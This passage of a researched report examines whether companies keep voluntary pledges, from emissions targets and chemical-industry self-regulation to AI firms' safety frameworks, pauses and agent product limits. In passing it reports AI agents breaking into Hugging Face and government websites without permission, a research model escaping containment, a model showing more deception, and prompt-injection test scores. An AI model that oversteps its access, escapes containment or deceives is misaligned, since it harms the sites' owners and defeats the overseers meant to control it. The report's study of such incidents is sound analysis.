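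In the earlier model's terms, these firms gained R by making a promise and lost almost nothing by not keeping it. The exceptions were firms that were open about failing. After headlines about missed targets at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, their shares fell by roughly 4 and 6 percent relative to what researchers would have expected, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but Jiang and colleagues reasonably worry that the public punishes companies more for admitting failure than for failing.

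The 61 percent of firms that met their targets may not deserve much credit either. They reported their own results. They also chose their own targets, so some may have promised cuts they expected to make anyway. Jiang and colleagues compared firms that met their targets with firms that didn't, so their study can't show what either group would have emitted without a target.

### Responsible Care

The best evidence on whether a pledge changes behaviour comes from the American chemical industry. In 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and years of falling public trust, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes listed over 100 management practices, including continued reductions in waste, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach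 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than chemical companies outside the association, rather than counting breaches. That comparison is close to what Downs and colleagues mean by the depth of an agreement. King and Lenox used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others in the same line of business, after adjusting for size.

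Members improved no faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That control weakens the test, because it leaves only companies that joined or left the programme during the period to reveal an effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped members improve faster than non-members.

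The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period, but that trend alone doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. The programme could still have helped indirectly, since non-members began improving faster after 1990, perhaps because it drew attention to companies that hadn't joined. A comparison between members and non-members would not show such a benefit.

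Companies with higher emissions than others of their size and type were more likely to be members. King and Lenox had predicted this, because such companies have the most to gain from looking respectable. A promise without penalties can therefore attract companies with poor records, whereas von Stein worried about the opposite kind of selection. But members may only have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more accurately.

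King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's self-regulation, which another scholar had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's association twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so outside enforcement may not fully explain its success. The chemical industry later moved towards outside enforcement too. In its reply to the research, reported in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it mentioned a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

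### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their further promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Only the promise to publish had a deadline, which was February 2025.

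Most assessments cover the promise to publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, counted a company as falling short if it hadn't publicly fulfilled every component by 10 February 2025. Ten of the original 16 signatories fell short, six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Companies did better on the looser test of having published any framework at all, which 12 of the 20 signatories had met by November 2025.

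In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. They rate the written frameworks and don't measure whether the companies followed them. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the third-highest-scoring framework, G42's.

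A company can score well for its written framework and then ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on a model's testing and limits) although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. An early draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month after the model's release, left the thresholds out.

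None of these assessments measures whether a company kept its promise not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous. The frameworks make this hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether a company should have stopped unless it specified when it would have to stop. All 12 frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most of the companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

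### Weakened promises to refrain

The most recent evidence on pledges not to do something comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it. Only five of the nine companies publish safety frameworks, and the index reports that four of those five (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger limits.

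Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military use, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Of all these pledges, the military bans are the closest to a non-goal in a usage policy, because they ruled out something customers wanted and would pay for.

In both cases, the index counts a weaker text or policy as a retreat, even if the company announced the change. It records no case of a company carrying on when its old pledge required a pause. The findings are therefore more about companies changing their pledges than secretly breaking them. Four companies are also far too few to give a general rate, and the institute relies mainly on public information that it can't verify.

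AI companies that weaken their pledges can't count on the silence that protected firms with emissions targets. Axios reported the weakened pledges in a 2026 article headlined *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. But publicity doesn't guarantee a penalty. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company still received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, and the highest grade overall. The reviewers could hardly have ranked the other companies higher, since they had also retreated or had promised less.

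### Specific wording, deadlines and outside checks

The studies measured such different things that averaging their results would be meaningless.

| Study | Pledge | What counted as falling short | Type of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments | No adequate public evidence | To do |
| Jiang and colleagues | Emissions targets for 2020 | A reported miss; disappearances counted separately | To do |
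| King and Lenox | Responsible Care | No faster improvement than non-members | To do |
| The Midas Project | Seoul commitments | Any component not publicly fulfilled by the deadline | Mostly to do |
| Future of Life Institute | Pause pledges and military bans | A weakened or reversed commitment | To refrain |

Specific wording makes a failure easier to prove, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make companies comply. The emissions targets had numbers and dates, and almost a third of them disappeared anyway. Parts of the White House commitments were so vague that a company could defend nearly any conduct as consistent with them. Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as "advancing privacy", and this vagueness was a main reason their scorers disagreed.

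When a pledge has a deadline, outsiders know when to check it. The Midas Project could grade the Seoul signatories in February 2025 because they had promised to publish by then. But the company also knows when a missed pledge will embarrass it, and most of the firms that dropped their emissions targets did so before the final year. A promise that an agent will never merge its own code has no deadline, so it could lapse with no set date for anyone to check it.

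The case for outside checking is stronger, though none of the studies tested it directly. The contrast between chemicals and nuclear power supports it, and Jiang and colleagues found that firms whose emissions got more media coverage met more of their targets and dropped fewer. But in countries that required environmental disclosure, firms met fewer targets because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that under pressure, dropping a target may hurt a firm less than missing it. A checker therefore needs to record what companies promise as well as examine what they report.

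Promises not to do something are harder to check, as with the bans in architecture decision records, but a developer could make such a promise easier to check by also promising to do something. For example, a developer that has ruled out automatic merging could promise to publish a monthly list of the changes its agent proposed and the people who merged them. An auditor could compare the list with the project's history, and customers would know to ask why if a month's list never appeared.

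## When have AI companies kept or withdrawn a promise to hold back?

Google's is the best known of the military bans that AI companies have since reversed. In early 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June Google said it wouldn't renew its Maven contract, and within a week it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and two broader classes of harmful or unlawful technology. Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

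Google seems to have given up business at least once because of the list. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

Google needed no one else's approval to change the list, and on 4 February 2025 it removed all of it without advance notice. Two executives wrote that day that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Commercial pressure had also grown, because Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all opened their models to American defence work in the previous few months. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which are much harder to check than a ban on weapons.

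Some employees objected, but there is no sign that customers left. Google's parent company published its quarterly results on the same day, so its share price can't show what investors thought of the change. The employees who had pushed Google to make the promise were probably also the main people holding the company to it, and by 2025 they had less power. Google had dismissed dozens of workers in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

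### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted largely of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give serious help with making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place before going further. If it couldn't build the required safeguards in time, it would have to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote the company's description of the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

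A footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions to its restrictions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, although it would then have to press the US government to act. An AI company can expect to face such a competitor eventually. The policy's changelog describes the most notable changes in version 2.0 but omits this one, so readers who relied on the changelog would have missed it.

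Anthropic also edited the policy when its practice fell short. In a public, dated log, Anthropic (2026) admits to several small lapses in the policy's first year, which it found in its own review. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months because, Anthropic said, rushing made the tests worse.

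### What the policy achieved

The policy's main success was a set of safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy required such safeguards before a model could launch, and that this led a growing organisation to build them faster.

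That is the company's own account, and it had other reasons to stop customers from making weapons with its products. But the account is plausible, because a launch requirement gives the people who build safeguards a strong case for getting staff and money. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring such frameworks by law.

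Anthropic narrowed one of the security requirements in the same month that it had to meet it. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, no longer required security against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk, because the danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded one. That may well be right, but Anthropic still wrote the standard, revised it and judged whether it had met it.

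### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three main reasons.

The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

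Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. It had expected that a company reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade others to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the later requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible". Competition added to the difficulty. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told *TIME* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

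The new version took effect on the day it was announced, so people who had relied on the old one got no warning. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors, but the Trust can't veto a change. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also needs the Trust's consent when it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other developers already impose.

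### Was it ever a promise?

Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that drops the promise then was never bound by it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the pause the one commitment in the policy that restrained Anthropic, and notes that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made that commitment. Anthropic later raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's and filed to go public. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions.

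Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, disputes this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in a footnote that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was making commitments it couldn't withdraw. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. The footnote is a poor defence because the company benefited from the confidence that the main text created.

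However, the critics go too far in saying that the promise never bound Anthropic. The company seems to have built the 2025 safeguards because of it, and describes them as affordable. More accurately, the promise held while the burden of keeping it was limited. Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels at which a pause looked likely, and explained why. Withdrawing it openly was better than breaking it secretly, but that is little comfort to anyone who had counted on a pause.

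Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, were at first critical of Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause, but ended up mildly in favour. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They thought dropping the commitment openly was better than keeping it and then using the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They still worried that other companies would drop similar commitments without matching Anthropic's added transparency.

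Anthropic lost some trust over the withdrawal, but it doesn't seem to have lost much money. At the time, it was still refusing to drop other limits in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### When Anthropic must still delay

The current policy requires a delay only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automating AI research. Whether a delay is required also depends on what competitors are doing.

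| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

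Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply if Anthropic and two rivals all had highly capable models and one of the rivals was careless. Anthropic would have no lead, and not every competitor could argue that its model was safe. Anthropic expects roughly this situation. The promises cover the cases in which waiting would disadvantage it least. In April 2026 the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

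*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached the threshold in November and disclosed this in an amended share prospectus on the 10th. The threshold is met if Anthropic sees AI double the pace of AI progress, or expects it to. Anthropic judged that it had been met based on what it expected from future models. Two days after the disclosure, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

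Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several plans, such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for sabotage. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had already completed one of them in October, ahead of a January 2027 target, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. None of the plans requires a pause. The old policy would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, even at the lower threshold of being able to automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic now only recommends that the whole industry make such arguments.

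On 8 July, Anthropic had changed its definition of the threshold to specify that it would not be met if AI was merely making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its public report, and Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

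Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to avoid the threshold. This weighs against the suspicion that it moved the line just before reaching it. One of Anthropic's arguments for version 3.0 was that the threat of a pause gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold. The November declaration fits that argument, since admitting it now had much milder consequences. Outsiders can't check the forecast, though. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

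### Microsoft's limits on superintelligence

Microsoft AI's statement about limiting autonomy is much vaguer. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs the division, announced that it would work towards very advanced AI that stays under human control and mostly specialises in particular fields, such as medicine. This AI would not be "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Suleyman didn't define a high degree of autonomy, name a product that Microsoft would refuse to build, or explain how the company might change its position. He described "real restrictions on autonomy" partly as a hope.

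It is unclear what would break Suleyman's promise. Microsoft owns GitHub, which added automatic merging to Agentic Workflows in 2026. An agent that merges code without human review is highly autonomous on the scale Feng and colleagues proposed. But Suleyman was writing about superintelligence, so Microsoft can reasonably answer that his statement never covered coding tools.

His position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has moved further. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, when he ran a different company, he gave it as an example of something AI shouldn't do without human oversight and suggested that it might need a licence, like work with anthrax. He has since said that Microsoft is pursuing it. The two remarks are compatible if people supervise each round of improvement. The 2025 statement doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement, but it includes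 a warning that a system which keeps improving itself would need containing "in perpetuity" and that nobody has a reassuring plan for doing so.

Suleyman also acknowledged that less safe systems might develop faster, which puts pressure on Microsoft to loosen whatever limits it has in mind. Microsoft could do so without amending anything or giving notice. The statement may still influence the people who join his team, but its wording leaves outsiders with almost nothing to enforce.

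### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back several times in 2026, although it had promised less than Anthropic once had. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to reducing risks sufficiently during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, but doesn't specify in advance that OpenAI must stop training for any length of time. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. A dispute later arose over whether the framework legally binds the company.

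| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
| By mid-August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run for longer | A break-in by its agents, and signs that the Astra model had reached a Critical level in cybersecurity |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model that gained limited internet access |
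| 28 September (reported) | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

The July case shows that restraint may have little to do with a published promise. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave a few staff access to the model, withdrew that access after the model failed in unexpected ways, and used the failures to design new tests. A careful engineering team would do the same with any faulty product.

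The August slowdown is the best evidence that the framework had an effect, although the restrictions began because of a break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running many of its leading models inside its research systems immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It concluded later, on 7 August, that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

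But the conclusion about Astra led OpenAI to monitor all of the model's tool use, not just its use during training and tests, and to apply its strictest security to any work involving the model. Much of that work stayed on hold until it met the new standard. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. A published rule seems to have made OpenAI take expensive measures, though the company had just gained a good reason to take them anyway.

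A model's escape is the more likely explanation for OpenAI's training pause in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* ties the pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, the day that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives as the start of the pause. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that it both set and judged. It resumed after eleven days. Leading models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

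Commercial reasons may have made the pause easier. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported earlier in September that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also discussing a pause that rival companies would join. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), which gave them another reason to avoid accidents. But these pressures had existed for weeks, so they don't explain why OpenAI stopped when it did.

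OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell whether a rule blocked the release or executives decided against it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that it also showed more deception. OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of alignment, but it hadn't published a pass mark.

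OpenAI would also have had reason to hold the model back to protect its reputation. It had just admitted that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet the president the next day. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been reckless even for a company with no interest in safety. OpenAI gave up a planned October release and launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

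Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to act on it, while OpenAI paused without having made a comparable promise. In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. A reader of the two companies' 2024 policies would probably have expected the reverse. One possible reason is that an escape is hard to dispute, whereas people can disagree for months about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. However, a company that relies on incidents to decide when to pause will do so only after something has gone wrong.

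### Can one developer's restraint make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0, if correct, would count against many promises to hold back. Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. The careful one falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the rest of the industry. The world could then be more dangerous than if the careful developer had continued.

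The argument is logically sound, but it depends on two quantities that nobody has measured: the risk that the careful developer's own work adds, and how much its presence among the leading companies reduces the risk from everyone else. A pause makes things worse only if the reduction is larger than the added risk. A developer has a financial reason to overestimate its good influence, and every company that considers itself the responsible one can use the same reasoning. If they all do, they all continue, even if each would prefer that everyone stop.

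Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The length of a pause also matters. A company that stops for eleven days to repair its containment is unlikely to lose its place in the industry, so OpenAI's September pause is not evidence for or against the argument. The argument applied more strongly to Anthropic's old commitment, because that pause would have lasted until the company had safeguards that might be impossible to build alone.

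Williams and Freund also object that a report admitting to high risk while justifying a release wouldn't have the same effect as a pause. A pause by a leading company would be a credible signal that it considered the danger serious, and might push governments and competitors to act. Beaumont describes OpenAI's September decisions as part of a broader industry push to slow down, with Altman among several leaders calling for it. This is consistent with the signalling argument, although the incidents themselves could have alarmed everyone just as much.

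The argument against restraint is usually about training the most powerful models, but a version of it applies to ordinary product limits. Suppose 100 customers want an agent that merges its own code. A careful developer's agent would cause each customer one harmful merge a year, and a rival's would cause two. If the careful developer refuses to ship the feature and 60 customers switch to the rival, harmful merges rise from 100 to 120, even if human review prevents all of them for the 40 who stay. If only 40 switch, the total falls to 80. In this example, refusing reduces harm as long as fewer than half of the customers switch.

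A developer that limits its products could at least estimate these numbers from its sales and error reports. It would also keep its place in research whatever happened, so it has less excuse to abandon the limit than a company facing an indefinite halt to training.

Conditional promises are one answer to the problem, since a developer that stops only when its rivals do can't fall behind by stopping. They require each company to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. It suggests independent bodies could eventually judge every developer's safety arguments. Williams and Freund propose some commitments that a company could keep without waiting for its rivals or falling far behind them, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals and a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability.

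## Have agent makers kept the limits they announced for their own products?

A company decides how much its agents may do alone every time it releases a new version, whereas it may never have to decide whether to halt training. OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries, in January 2025. It folded Operator into ChatGPT agent that July and launched Dots, personal agents that keep working in the background, in September 2026. OpenAI described each product's limits at release, so readers can compare the descriptions.

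### What Operator would not do

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) set four limits on the agent:

- It would decline some sensitive tasks, such as banking transactions and decisions on job applications.
- It would ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- It would hand control to the user to enter passwords and payment details.
- It would need close supervision on email and financial sites, an arrangement that OpenAI called Watch Mode.

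Refusing banking transactions is the clearest non-goal, because the other three limits let the agent do a task but kept a person involved.

OpenAI wrote that Operator "should ask for approval", but "should" is a weak word in technical documents. Under the usual convention for internet standards, "must" marks an absolute requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which OpenClaw came to support, also uses "should" for human approval. Under its specifications from November 2024 to November 2025, a person "should" always be able to deny an agent's use of a tool, so a developer with a good reason can leave out that ability and still comply with the standard.

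When OpenAI gave Operator a new model in May 2025, it wrote in the launch post that "we aim to have the model ask the user" before finalising an action. OpenAI was promising to try, without guaranteeing that the model would always ask.

Operator's private instructions were more specific than the public ones. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of the private text, which a researcher had extracted from the product. The instructions told the agent to get confirmation before deleting or editing data, making appointments, managing accounts and moving files, as well as before purchases and messages, but not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart. OpenAI could have shortened the list of actions needing confirmation without changing its launch post.

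OpenAI also called Operator a research preview that would "evolve based on user feedback", so readers had fair warning that the limits might change.

### The same rule with a different model

OpenAI trained Operator to follow most of these limits, so how well they held depended on the model. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced a model based on GPT-4o with one based on o3 and said that its approach to safety was the same (OpenAI, 2025). In its tests, the agent's refusals of prohibited financial tasks rose from 97 to 100 percent, while its refusals of acceptable tasks fell from 30 to 13 percent. Both changes support the usual argument for giving agents more freedom as they improve.

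The next model was less encouraging. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on the day of the launch, compared the new agent with both versions of Operator:

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation before a relevant action | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
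| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The wording of the rule against account transfers hadn't changed, but the new agent failed to refuse 11 percent of the test requests, compared with 2 percent for its predecessor. These are scores on test prompts, not failure rates in ordinary use, and OpenAI deserves some credit for printing the old scores beside the new ones. It still released the agent, which followed the limit that came closest to a flat refusal less reliably than its predecessor had.

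OpenAI said that the 91 percent confirmation score was an underestimate because the test had wrongly marked many confirmations as failures. A missed confirmation is also much less worrying when an agent is moving a file than when it is spending money. On the most serious actions, the agent asked before every financial transaction and every change to editing permissions, and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages.

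### Limits with an expiry clause

ChatGPT agent could do more than Operator. It could run programs through a terminal (a text interface for giving commands to a computer) and read a user's files and email through connected services. These abilities made it more exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them. OpenAI responded with three restrictions.

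Watch Mode paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The terminal could fetch little from the internet beyond images and certain datasets. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't use the agent to extract stored information about the user.

OpenAI wrote that it "may revisit" each of these restrictions. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* quoted the company as saying, more generally, that it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users. As with OpenClaw's "for now", lifting these limits wouldn't break a promise. But OpenAI didn't say what evidence would lead it to lift them, so outsiders can't tell whether it lifted a limit because the danger had passed or because the limit had become inconvenient.

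OpenAI attached no such note to the refusal of account transfers. That refusal is the closest thing in the card to a lasting non-goal, though OpenAI never called it permanent either.

ChatGPT agent could already carry on in some cases when it asked the user for feedback and got none, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. The entry places the agent between levels 2 and 4 on the five-level scale of autonomy.

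### Dots

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026, during its eleven-day training pause and a day after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the new agents ran on the older GPT-6 Astra. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat. It asks for approval before sensitive actions.

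A Dot also looks for work that nobody has assigned. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's launch post, which says that a Dot reads the user's connected apps in the background with read-only tools. One early tester's Dot found an unsent invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester had approved. The approval rule from January 2025 still applied in that example, but the agent now chose the task.

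Watch Mode doesn't fit this kind of product, because an agent that stops whenever its user looks away can't watch an inbox overnight. In December OpenAI added an activity view. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), it lets users monitor, stop or redirect what their Dots are doing. That helps users who are already worried, but Watch Mode was meant to make people supervise even if they weren't.

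OpenAI dropped the other 2025 arrangements more quietly. ChatGPT agent launched without memory, but OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that Dots "learn what matters to you". Operator handed control to users to enter passwords. Ortiz reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. This may be safer than typing a password into a browser that an agent controls, but it also lets the agent sign in while the account's owner is away.

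OpenAI has also moved some of the decisions to the user. According to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users "define what they [Dots] can do on their own", partly through a feature called Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts. As with GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a setting can protect the person who chooses it, but the setting is a much weaker basis for a public promise because OpenAI can no longer say what all Dots will do.

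OpenAI did not have to amend the 2025 texts to do any of this, because it released a different product with different limits. The old Operator post is still online with a notice that ChatGPT agent replaced it, and *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) is now labeled "This launch post is outdated." Keeping the old pages online is useful because it allows this comparison, but neither notice lists the limits that changed, so customers have to find the changes themselves.

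### Who presses "buy"

The approval rule for purchases has lasted longest. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay for things. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Wallet then pays with a token, a substitute for the card number.

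ChatGPT Wallet is stricter than Operator in one respect. Operator's model was trained to ask before it submitted an order, but it could fail to do so. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that Wallet "requires a security check for every purchase" and that agents never get the card details. If the system works as described, Dot can't complete a Wallet payment without that check, even if it is confused or manipulated. In commitment-device terms, OpenAI replaced a soft limit on the agent with a fairly hard one.

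However, the hard limit may not cover every purchase. Many people store their card details with online shops, and a Dot can now sign in to websites. If it can place an order with a stored card, Wallet's security check might never appear, and the user would depend on the Dot to ask first.

OpenAI also doesn't intend the limit to last. It told users to expect that, over time, they would be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, categories of purchase or time periods in advance. For example, a person could let an agent spend up to $200 a month on groceries without approving each order. OpenAI says it would add stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user had authorised.

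For almost two years, OpenAI kept a limit that it openly wanted to remove, even while competing with Meta's agent, Muse. The January 2025 promise is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI built Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and had to preserve customers' rights to dispute a charge, so it would have needed clear proof that the customer had agreed to each purchase even if it had published nothing about Operator. It also had to win over customers who, as Steele notes, had been reading about its models breaking into other companies' systems.

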